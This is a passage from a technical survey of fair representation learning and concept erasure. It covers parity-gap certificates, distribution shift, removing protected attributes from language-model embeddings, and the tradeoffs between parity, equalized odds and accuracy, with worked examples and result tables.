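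When the densities differ, the owner can estimate the best adversary's parity gap by drawing samples from the known densities. According to Balunović and colleagues' formula, about 87,000 samples per group keep the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and generating them requires no further data about people. The encoders are trained to minimise a related measure of the difference between the two densities, because the gap itself gives no usable gradient.

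For categorical records, the fairest pair of one-to-one encoders matches the most common record in one group with the most common in the other, the second most common with the second, and so on. In the three-value example, the shares from most to least common are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for group 0, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for group 1. This matching cuts the largest possible gap from 0.20 to 0.10. But it may give good and bad credit risks the same vector, so Balunović and colleagues offer a second matching that first separates people by their predicted label.

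All of this requires the densities of the original records, which an owner normally has to estimate. If the total variation distance between the estimated and true density is less than η/2 in each group, the true worst-case gap exceeds the calculated one by at most η. In the bell-curve example, if group 1's true mean is 1.2 instead of 1, the density estimate is off by 0.04. A lender can then produce a gap of 0.04 even though the owner calculated a gap of 0.

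No finite sample can guarantee that the estimate is this close without further assumptions, such as a limit on how abruptly the density changes. Balunović and colleagues therefore checked their limits by training probes. On Adult, the limit on any adversary's accuracy was 61.1%, equivalent to a parity gap of 0.22, and the probe reached 59.6%. A large probe reached 84.6% on a representation from the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. Accuracy on the income task was 84.4% for the flows and 86.1% for the adversarial method. The check is encouraging, but a probe that stays below the limit does not prove that the density estimate is right.

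The experiments used only tabular data, and the researchers dropped uninformative columns to make the densities easier to estimate. Estimating densities is much harder for high-dimensional data such as images.

### Adding noise so that a sample is informative

Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise to every vector, so that different people's possible vectors overlap and a sample gives information about people outside it. The noise also makes an adversary network unnecessary. Each person's possible vectors form a bell curve, and averaging the curves of the sampled people in a group estimates that group's density. For any vector, their auditor picks the group with the higher estimated density.

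The auditor's gap may be smaller than the largest possible one. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove that the average shortfall is at most

2·exp(R² / 2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where R is the length of the longest vector before noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups in the sample. With 10,000 people per group, this gives 0.07 when R equals σ, 0.30 when R is twice σ and 3.6 when R is three times σ. The last figure is useless.

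The noise levels used in practice can be far too low for the theorem to be useful. One experiment on Adult used σ = 0.015, for which the formula would give a number with more than 900 digits if the longest vector had a length of 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results with so little noise.

The formula also limits only the average over many samples, so an average shortfall of 0.01 can include a shortfall of 0.2 in one sample out of 20. Jovanović and colleagues reject the guarantee for this reason and because computing R for a neural network is intractable in general.

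The experiments are more encouraging. Gitiaux and Rangwala used artificial images of simple shapes, with shape as the protected attribute. They compared each method's estimate of the parity gap with the gap a new classifier produced.

| Method | Own estimate | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Adversary with group-normalised loss | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

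Noise made the estimate much more reliable, but the new classifier's parity gap still exceeded it. On Adult and the health records, with enough noise, the estimate was above the gap of every later classifier.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Condition for covering every classifier | Data in the experiments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | Independent sample from the population | Tables | At best within 1.5 points of the original data |
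| FRG | Also needs the best adversary and a valid t-test | Tables | Usually better than FARE, especially under strict limits |
| Fair normalizing flows | Accurate densities for both groups | Tables | 1.7 points below adversarial training on Adult |
| Gaussian noise | Heavy noise and a large sample, and then only on average | Tables and simple images | Similar to adversarial training on Adult |

Only FARE meets all five requirements. An owner who needs more accurate predictions might reasonably prefer FRG, but should describe the result as a test against a strong adversary rather than a limit that holds for every adversary.

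### When the population changes

All four methods assume that future people come from the same population as the sample. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful encoder can guarantee a limit on the parity gap without some such assumption. An encoder that gives everyone the same vector can, but it is useless. If an encoder gives at least two different vectors, then some person in group 0 and some person in group 1 must have different vectors. If all future applicants have the same vector as the person from their group, a lender can approve one whole group and refuse the other, which is a gap of 1.

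Their example is a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the encoder's designer had 10,000 and 20,000. A change in the groups' relative sizes does not by itself alter the parity gap, because the gap compares the rate in one group with the rate in the other. The gap can change if different kinds of people apply from each group, which can easily happen between branches, university courses or years.

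The proof assumes that a record always gets the same vector, which is no longer true if Gaussian noise is added to the vectors. The gap in any population is then at most 2Φ(R/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, R is the length of the longest vector and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To keep this limit below 0.08, σ has to be about ten times R. But the same limit applies to the difference in approval rates between people who would repay and people who would default, so the vectors would be nearly useless to a lender.

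It is more practical to assume that the population changes only by a limited amount. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how much a classifier's parity gap can grow when each group's distribution moves by at most a given distance. If that distance is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of vectors, the largest possible gap grows by at most the sum of the distances the two groups move. In the earlier recession example, group 1 moved by 0.06 and the gap grew by the same amount. The same movement would raise a FARE certificate from 0.27 to 0.33.

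The owner cannot tell from the old sample how far the population will move, so they have to assume a figure. Chen and colleagues studied a real change by applying income classifiers trained on 2014 census data for individual US states to 2018 data. They found that such a shift can both widen the parity gap and lower accuracy.

If the population changes, an owner using FARE can keep the same tree and compute a new certificate from counts in a new sample, provided that the sample records people's groups. Jovanović and colleagues tested a tree trained on Californian data from 2015 on data from 2016 and found some deterioration. With flows, the owner needs new density estimates, because the change in the population adds to the error in the old ones. With noise, the auditor needs a new sample, but the owner may not need a new encoder.

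Luo and colleagues say that FRG can handle label shift and concept drift because its limit does not use the task's labels. This is right for concept drift, in which the same records get different labels. In label shift, as Chen and colleagues define it, the base rates change while people with a given label and group look the same as before. That usually changes the mix of records within a group, as in the recession example, and FRG's test on the old population would not detect the resulting gap.

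## Removing the attribute from a trained model's representations

A data owner can also clean the vectors an encoder produces without retraining the encoder. Retraining a large language model is often impractical, and an owner who uses someone else's model may not be able to change its weights. The owner fits a function, the eraser, on vectors from people whose group is on record, then applies it to every vector before release. Researchers who study language models call this concept erasure. Below, X is the original vector and Z is the cleaned one that a buyer receives. Anyone who has X can still recover whatever the eraser removed.

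### Linear erasure

The simplest erasers remove only the difference between the groups' average vectors. Once every group has the same average vector, a linear probe, which predicts the group from a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, can't achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this theorem and credits it to *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023).

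If the two groups have equal mean vectors, a linear probe's average score is the same number m in both. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score in a group with m can't raise that group's average loss. Guessing m for everyone therefore gives an average loss no higher than the probe's.

LEACE equalises the means while changing the vectors as little as possible, as measured by the average squared change. Let μ be the mean of all vectors, Σ their covariance matrix and δ the difference between the two groups' means. If Σ is invertible, the eraser is

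r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction is a linear estimate of how far x lies towards one group, and the eraser subtracts that multiple of δ from x. A vector of 768 numbers loses only one dimension. In the following example, each vector has two numbers and all four people are equally common.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | (0, 0) and (2, 2) | (1, 0) and (3, 2) |
| Group 1 | (2, 0) and (4, 2) | (1, 0) and (3, 2) |

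Before erasure, the first number minus the second is 0 for everyone in group 0 and 2 for everyone in group 1, so a linear probe always predicts the group correctly. The formula replaces the first number with the second plus 1, and the groups become identical. Setting the first number to its average, 2, would also work, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1.

The owner needs group labels to fit LEACE but not to apply it. Belrose and colleagues also give a version that uses each person's group and can change the original vectors less.

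### Equal means and different spreads

Suppose the vectors in group 0 are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those in group 1 are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But a probe that measures the distance from (0, 0) identifies the group every time, and a lender could use that distance to approve everyone in one group and no one in the other, which is a parity gap of 1.

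Even a linear rule can discriminate here. A lender who approves everyone whose two numbers add up to more than 2 accepts half of group 1 and nobody from group 0, a gap of 0.50. An adversary that uses the same rule to predict the group has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. He et al. make the same point about AUROC.

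A fully trained logistic regression would give all eight vectors the same score, so an auditor who relied on it would miss both leaks. The regression's AUROC is 0.5 by construction on the data used to fit LEACE, but it may differ on new people because their group means will not match exactly.

Linear erasure also can't equalise the groups' means both overall and among people with the same label, unless it removes the linear signal for the task. The bank's base rates are 0.70 and 0.50. If a linear score in both groups averages m₁ for people who would repay and m₀ for people who would default, the groups' overall averages differ by 0.20 × (m₁ − m₀). That difference is zero only if m₁ and m₀ are equal, in which case the score has no linear relationship with repayment. He and colleagues prove this for any label and attribute that are associated. They offer a variant of LEACE that equalises the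 means within each label, but it leaves the overall difference in place and so doesn't suit statistical parity.

### What a later classifier can reveal

A buyer might train a classifier on linearly cleaned vectors and pass on only its decisions. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked whether those decisions can reveal the group. A log-linear model computes a linear score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Vectors are log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model can use them to predict the group with a cross-entropy more than a small ε below that of the best guess made without them.

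For classifiers with two labels, they prove that the decisions leak less than ε. The proof uses a simplified family of models that can output only two probabilities, such as 0.25 and 0.75. Feeding the decision of one such model into another gives a model that is also in the family, so by guardedness it leaks less than ε. Equal means are not enough to satisfy the theorem's assumption. In the example with different spreads, the rule that adds the two numbers belongs to the family and beats the guess.

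With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. Suppose group 0 is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group 1 is at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with all four points equally common. Both groups have mean (0, 0), but a log-linear classifier with four labels can have one weight vector pointing into each quadrant, so that each point gets its own quadrant's label. This is possible because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though the scores are linear. If a lender uses the four labels to decide which of four cards to offer, the card reveals the applicant's group.

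Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short web biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They computed vectors with BERT and used a linear eraser to remove gender from them. Log-linear probes for gender then scored at most 2 points above always guessing the larger group. Two-profession classifiers revealed little about gender. But classifiers with four to eight labels, trained so that their labels would reveal gender, recovered almost all the gender information. An ordinary profession classifier may leak much less, so this result matters most to an owner who can't rule out a hostile buyer.

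They also give a bound on the parity gap. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts the group with accuracy above 0.5 + ε, every binary linear classifier has a gap of at most 2ε. (Their figure is 4ε because they add the difference in refusals to the difference in approvals.) This is the earlier balanced-accuracy limit, restricted to linear classifiers. The bound has to use accuracy because cross-entropy can miss a leak. A model that always gives the correct group a probability of 50.1% is never wrong, yet its cross-entropy is barely below that of a coin toss.

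### Matching whole distributions

To stop nonlinear probes, an eraser has to match the groups' whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) do this in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* with LEOPARD, which projects each vector onto a subspace with a chosen number of dimensions. LEOPARD is trained to find the subspace that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. With the kernels they use, a true discrepancy of zero provably means that the distributions are identical, but how close training gets to zero has to be measured. Erasure usually works better when LEACE is applied first.

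Keeping fewer dimensions of the representation reduces leakage of the protected attribute but also removes useful information. On Bias in Bios, keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%. Always guessing the larger group scores 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both accuracies were 54.1%.

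The second test used tweets from equal groups, with dialect as a stand-in for race. The vectors came from a model already trained on sentiment. With 15 dimensions, the probe's accuracy for race fell from 88.0% to 57.2%, and accuracy for sentiment fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. The sentiment classifier's own parity gap fell from 0.13 to 0.03, but the probe shows that another classifier using the same vectors could still have a gap of 0.14. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that a linear projection has to discard many dimensions when the model encodes an attribute nonlinearly.

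### Obliviator

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a small neural network as the eraser to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This criterion measures how strongly smooth functions of the vector can covary with functions of the attribute. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

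Reducing HSIC alone would also destroy useful information, so the loss rewards dependence on the original vector and, if available, the task labels. After each round, Obliviator selects functions of the cleaned vectors that preserve as much useful information as possible and have no measured covariance with the attribute. The next round starts from those functions.

Akbari and colleagues report that the accuracy of their strongest probe fell to about chance on Bias in Bios and on two sets of tweets. With BERT's original vectors and no task labels, reducing accuracy in predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. They concede that the optimisation has no theoretical guarantee of reaching the best nonlinear eraser.

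One of their tests shows how easily a probe can fail to learn information that is still present. After they trained a larger eraser in a single round, neural-network probes scored at chance for gender, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries, reached about 80%. The neural networks reached a similar figure after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions.

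The fairness results raise the same doubt about the finished method. Akbari and colleagues measured how much the share of people assigned to each profession differed between men and women. On BERT's vectors, the average difference across the 28 professions fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147. Multiplying 0.0147 by 28 and halving the result gives 0.21. This is the parity gap a recruiter would have after contacting everyone assigned to the professions that the classifier gives more often to one gender. Vectors independent of gender would give a gap of 0. Either they measured fairness before erasure was complete, or their probes missed a good deal of the remaining gender information.

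The same calculation gives a gap of about 0.15 for LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, even though the gender probe scored less than a point above chance. The results look better for binary tasks. In predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, Obliviator reduced the classifier's parity gap between dialects from 0.219 to 0.006.

### The conditional autoencoder

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler loss:

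(error in reconstructing X from Z and A) + λ · HSIC(Z, A).

The encoder here is a small network that turns X into Z, while the language model stays frozen. As in the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, the decoder receives A separately. Training uses no adversary and requires no task labels.

The accompanying theorem, for discrete variables, assumes that the group A and another factor U together determine X, that different combinations of A and U give different vectors, and that U is independent of A. Under these assumptions, if the decoder reconstructs X perfectly and Z is independent of A, then Z contains as much information about X as any deterministic representation independent of A can.

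The theorem shows that if Z is independent of A and reconstruction is perfect, removing the attribute loses no other information. It does not show that training achieves this independence, which is one of its premises. The assumption about U also fails if U includes whether someone would repay and repayment rates differ between groups. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made the attribute depend increasingly on one of three hidden numbers. Probes for the attribute stayed at chance, but that number became steadily harder to recover from Z.

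The measurements are good. The table shows approximate results for BERT on Bias in Bios, from the paper's own comparison. Always guessing the larger group gives 53.7% accuracy.

| Method | Gender probe (%) | Profession (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99 | 81 |
| Obliviator, no task labels | 56 | 56 |
| Obliviator, task labels | 56 | 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56 | 74 |

The result reported for each method is the best trade-off from five trained versions, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. The autoencoder was also faster. Its longest run took 549 seconds, while 15 rounds of Obliviator without task labels took about 1,506 seconds.

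Other probes sometimes found more. On tweets with equal numbers from each dialect, a four-layer network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0%, and a method that compares each vector with its nearest neighbours with 57.3%. The last figure means a parity gap of 0.15 was possible.

Simai and colleagues also tested for independence without training a probe. They computed HSIC on groups of held-out tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the race labels. At the 5% level, about one test in 20 should reject independence by chance.

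| Tests rejecting independence, out of 20 | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors, either task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cleaned vectors, mention task | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Cleaned vectors, sentiment task | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The cleaned vectors still depend on race, though detecting this dependence reliably takes thousands of tweets. The theorem's premise therefore does not hold exactly for these vectors, and the method provides no guarantee for later classifiers.

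### When perfect removal can keep information

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much any eraser can preserve if Z contains nothing at all about A. The answer is

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the group is known. The eraser sees only X, so I(Z; X) equals I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A). The first term is zero under perfect erasure, and the second can't exceed H(X | A).

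The paper assumes that the number of possible vectors is finite and that no vector occurs in more than one group. The eraser can then treat each group differently without group labels as input. Under these assumptions, an eraser can reach the limit when the groups' distributions are permutations of each other, meaning that they contain the same probabilities, possibly in a different order.

Suppose group 0 has the vectors x₁ and x₂, group 1 has x₃ and x₄, and all four are equally common. The eraser maps x₁ and x₃ to z₁, and x₂ and x₄ to z₂. The original vector contains two bits of information, one of which is the group. The cleaned vector keeps the other bit and contains no information about the group.

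If the probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to randomise. Suppose x₃ now makes up 75% of group 1 and x₄ 25%. If the eraser sends x₃ to z₁ two thirds of the time and to z₂ otherwise, and always sends x₄ to z₂, both groups split evenly between z₁ and z₂. This keeps 0.66 bits, compared with a limit of 0.91.

Information about X may not be useful for the task. In the first example, if the people with x₁ and x₄ would repay and the others would default, half of the people at z₁ and half of those at z₂ would repay. A lender would then learn nothing about repayment, even though the eraser reaches the limit. Pairing x₁ with x₄ instead would preserve repayment perfectly, at the same limit. The theorem doesn't use task labels, so it can't be used to choose between the two pairings.

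Applying the result to real vectors also requires estimating each group's distribution, and perfect erasure is guaranteed only if the distributions are known. In experiments with word vectors and OpenAI text embeddings, the method based on this theory leaked less information about the attribute than the other erasers tested.

### Erasure and adversarial training in one test

Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with the adversarial scrubber of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, using BERT models fine-tuned for each task. Both methods had access to task labels. The researchers then tried to predict the protected attribute from the resulting vectors with three neural networks and seven support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy that any of them reached.

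After Obliviator, the probes predicted the protected attribute only at chance on all three datasets. With the other methods, including the scrubber, they stayed at least 12 points above chance for tweets that mention users, 13 for sentiment and 14 for biographies. The groups in the first dataset are equally large, so a classifier using the scrubber's vectors could still have a parity gap of at least 0.24. The comparison somewhat favours Obliviator, because the researchers ran it until these same kinds of probe were close to chance. But on biographies, a deeper network and random forests predicted the attribute no better than the original probes did.

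Removing the attribute from finished vectors could still be slow. For the fine-tuned biography model, Obliviator took 98 minutes with task labels, compared with about 12 minutes for BERT without fine-tuning. The study reports running times for two other erasers but not for the scrubber, and it does not directly compare the stability of erasure and scrubbing, so its evidence in favour of erasure concerns only leakage.

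## What enforcing parity in the representation costs

When a larger share of one group would repay, a lender who approves both groups at the same rate must refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would default. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) derives a lower limit on the number of these mistakes from the base rates alone.

### The error bound

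Let π₀ and π₁ be the base rates of the two groups, e₀ and e₁ the shares of each group that the lender gets wrong, and r the approval rate in both groups. A lender who made no mistakes in group 0 would approve a share π₀ of it. Each wrong approval adds one person to the approvals and each wrong refusal takes one away, so e₀ is at least |r − π₀|. In the same way, e₁ is at least |r − π₁|. Therefore

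e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

The last step holds because going from π₀ to π₁ by way of r can't be shorter than going directly.

With base rates of 0.2 and 0.6, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more. The table gives the lowest possible error rates for several approval rates.

| Approval rate in both groups | Error, base rate 0.2 | Error, base rate 0.6 | Sum |
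|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Every approval rate from 0.2 to 0.6 reaches the limit, but who is affected by the mistakes depends on the rate. Suppose the group with the base rate of 0.6 has 1,000 members and the other has 400. Approving 20% of each group causes at least 400 mistakes, while approving 60% causes at least 160. A lender who cares only about the total will prefer 60%, where all 160 mistakes are loans to members of the smaller group who will default. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can stay low even if a minority has a high error rate.

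If the lender has a parity gap of Δ, the limit becomes

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − Δ.

A gap of 0.10 lowers the limit from 0.40 to 0.30. The total variation distance between the groups' representations can replace Δ, since no classifier's gap exceeds it. An owner who certifies that no buyer's gap can exceed 0.10 has also shown that every buyer's error rates will add up to at least 0.30 on a task with these base rates.

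The bound matters less for a lender who already makes many mistakes. The bank in the first section is wrong about 13% of group 0 and 15% of group 1, a sum of 0.28. The groups' base rates differ by 0.20, so the bound doesn't rule out reaching parity without making more mistakes.

In a similar case, Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, and gave the adversary increasing weight. The last column below is the difference in base rates minus the measured parity gap.

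| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With a weight of 5, the parity gap fell by 83% and the overall error rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but barely reduced the gap further. The bound hardly changed between these two settings, so it can't explain the additional error, which more likely came from excessive adversarial pressure.

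They also proved that an invariant representation brings the groups' error rates close together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is similar for both groups. In the experiment, the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.112 with the strongest one.

### Parity makes the errors unequal

Parity also conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. As at the bank in the first section, a lender that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap equal to the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. The gap is zero only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which makes the decisions independent of repayment.

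Take 100 people from each group and approve 40 from each with as few mistakes as possible.

| | Base rate 0.2 | Base rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 20 of 20 | 40 of 60 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 20 of 80 | 0 of 40 |
| Share of approved people who repay | 50% | 100% |

A third of the reliable applicants in the second group are refused credit, while every reliable applicant in the first group receives it. Approval also indicates a different risk of default in each group, because half of the approved applicants in the first group default and none of those in the second do.

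Parikh and colleagues measured these effects on five tables of records and two chest X-ray tasks, using the altered data from their audit, which had wider differences in base rates. In the Dutch census data, the task was to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation, and the base rates were 0.20 for women and 0.62 for men. The researchers then used normalizing flows to match the groups' distributions. The equalized odds gap measures how far the true and false positive rates differ between the groups. Each entry gives the value after ordinary training and then after matching, averaged over three runs.

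| Data | AUROC for the task | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Adult census | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
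| X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

The Dutch results are the clearest example of the conflict. Matching almost eliminated the parity gap, but the equalized odds gap grew sixfold and the model became much worse at ranking people. The difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions that were correct also rose from 0.27 to 0.63. The AUROC of probes predicting sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52 overall, close to chance, but rose slightly among people with the same label, from 0.77 to 0.79. When one group has many more positive cases, its overall distribution can match the other group's only if people with the same label are represented differently in the two groups.

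The other tables give the conclusion weaker support because the results depend on the cutoff for a positive prediction. Parikh and colleagues chose the cutoff that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. With a cutoff of 0.5 instead, matching increased the equalized odds gap only in the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22, and reduced it in the other four tables. They attribute three of these reductions (Adult, Taiwan and COMPAS) to a model that makes few positive predictions for anyone, which keeps both gaps small without improving the model. That explanation doesn't cover Communities and Crime, where the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

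### How much of the cost comes from the representation

A lender can achieve parity by adjusting one score and leaving the hidden layers alone, but a data owner needs parity for every classifier that a buyer could train. Meeting the second requirement reduces accuracy at least as much as meeting the first. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) explains that any classifier on a fair representation is also a fair classifier on the original data, so the best fair classifier on the original data is at least as accurate as any classifier on the representation.

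Parikh and colleagues measured the difference on the Dutch data.

| What they matched between the sexes | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The final score | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| The whole representation | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Requiring parity in a single score accounts for less than half of the loss in AUROC. The rest comes from matching the whole representation across groups, at least with this method.

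A better encoder might reach parity with less loss of performance. With the original Dutch base rates, 0.33 and 0.63, matching the representation also gave an AUROC of 0.71, and the two groups' error rates added up to 0.70, while the lower bound on that sum is only about 0.30. Parikh and colleagues used the strongest matching setting for these results and report that weaker settings gave a better balance between parity and performance. Flows for categorical records can also give the same vector to people with different labels, which would discard information that the encoder doesn't need to remove for parity.

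### Why the X-ray models lost so little

On the X-rays, matching lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and halved the equalized odds gap. The results for different strengths of matching help explain this. The figures below are for fluid in the lungs.

| Matching strength | AUROC, diagnosis | AUROC, probe for sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.978 | 0.147 | 0.102 |
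| 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| 0.50 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 0.95 | 0.830 | 0.623 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

The equalized odds gap first falls and then rises because a model with equal error rates still has a parity gap. In the test data, 20.5% of women and 30.9% of men had fluid in the lungs, a difference of 0.104. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to a difference of about 0.5 between the true and false positive rates. A model with equal error rates would have a parity gap of about 0.5 × 0.104 ≈ 0.05.

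The difference in disease rates would justify a gap of 0.05 between men and women, but the ordinary model's gap was almost three times as large. Reducing the gap made the error rates more equal until it reached about 0.05, and less equal after that. For the Dutch data, the same calculation gives a justified gap of about 0.27, and the ordinary model's gap was only 0.30, so almost all of the reduction towards parity made the error rates less equal.

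Parikh and colleagues conclude that invariance is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. The Dutch results fit this conclusion better than the X-ray results, where even the strongest matching improved both measures of fairness with little loss of AUROC. But that matching also made the predicted risks less accurate. The average predicted risk of fluid in the lungs was about 27% for women and 28% for men, which overestimated the women's risk by 7 percentage points and underestimated the men's by 3. These errors matter to a doctor who reads the score as a probability.

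### Class-conditional invariance

A data owner who wants equal error rates can aim for class-conditional invariance, in which Z has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true label. Any classifier on Z then has the same approval rate in both groups for reliable applicants. The same is true for applicants who would default, so the classifier satisfies equalized odds. As with parity, this assumes that neither the classifier nor the cutoff uses group membership.

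The property survives changes in base rates. In group a, the distribution of Z is a mixture,

p(z | a) = πₐ · p(z | would repay) + (1 − πₐ) · p(z | would default).

If the base rate changes but people with a given label and group look the same as before, only the proportions of the mixture change. Class-conditional invariance still holds because it depends only on the two distributions being mixed. Marginal invariance usually breaks, as in the earlier recession example, because it requires the two groups' mixtures to match.

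Suppose that in both groups an encoder gives "high" to 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default, and that a lender approves everyone with "high".

| Base rates | Approval rates | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture formula also limits the parity gap. Subtracting one group's mixture from the other's leaves (π₀ − π₁) times the difference between the distributions of Z for the two labels. So no classifier on Z, even one trained to maximize the gap, can exceed the difference in base rates.

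Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance by training models on data with equal base rates and then evaluating them on populations with increasingly different base rates. With marginal invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

However, their evidence that the class-conditional method reduces unfairness on tabular data is inconsistent. The main results and an appendix listing each training run give different equalized odds gaps for the same method and data.

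| Data | Ordinary training | Class-conditional, main results | Class-conditional, individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07–0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

An average of three runs can't be 0.08 if the lowest of them is 0.41. If the individual runs are right, the method made the gap on Adult much larger and clearly helped only on COMPAS. Other appendix tables agree with the main results, and the figures for ordinary training and marginal invariance agree throughout, so the list of runs may come from a different version of the method. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

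The X-ray results don't have this problem. With the strongest class-conditional matching, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.102 to 0.016 for fluid in the lungs and from 0.092 to 0.014 for an enlarged heart. AUROC for the diagnosis fell by about 0.005 in both tasks. But marginal matching at half strength did about as well, with gaps of 0.019 and 0.010.

Class-conditional invariance can also hide medically important differences. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease later in women, so the women with the diagnosis are more seriously ill than the men. Making the distributions of vectors identical for diagnosed women and men gives some severely ill women the same vectors as mildly ill men. A doctor who relies on those vectors can't tell which of these patients needs treatment first.

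### The case for parity

All of these losses are measured against the recorded labels, which are assumed to be correct. Suppose that 60% of each group deserve a positive label, but because of past discrimination only a third of the deserving people in the first group were recorded as positive. The recorded base rates are then 0.2 and 0.6. A classifier that identifies exactly the deserving people satisfies parity, but measured against the records it is wrong about 40% of the first group. Its error rates in the two groups add up to 0.4, the minimum that Zhao and Gordon's bound allows, although it has made no real mistakes. It also appears to violate equalized odds, with a false positive rate of 50% in the first group and 0% in the second.

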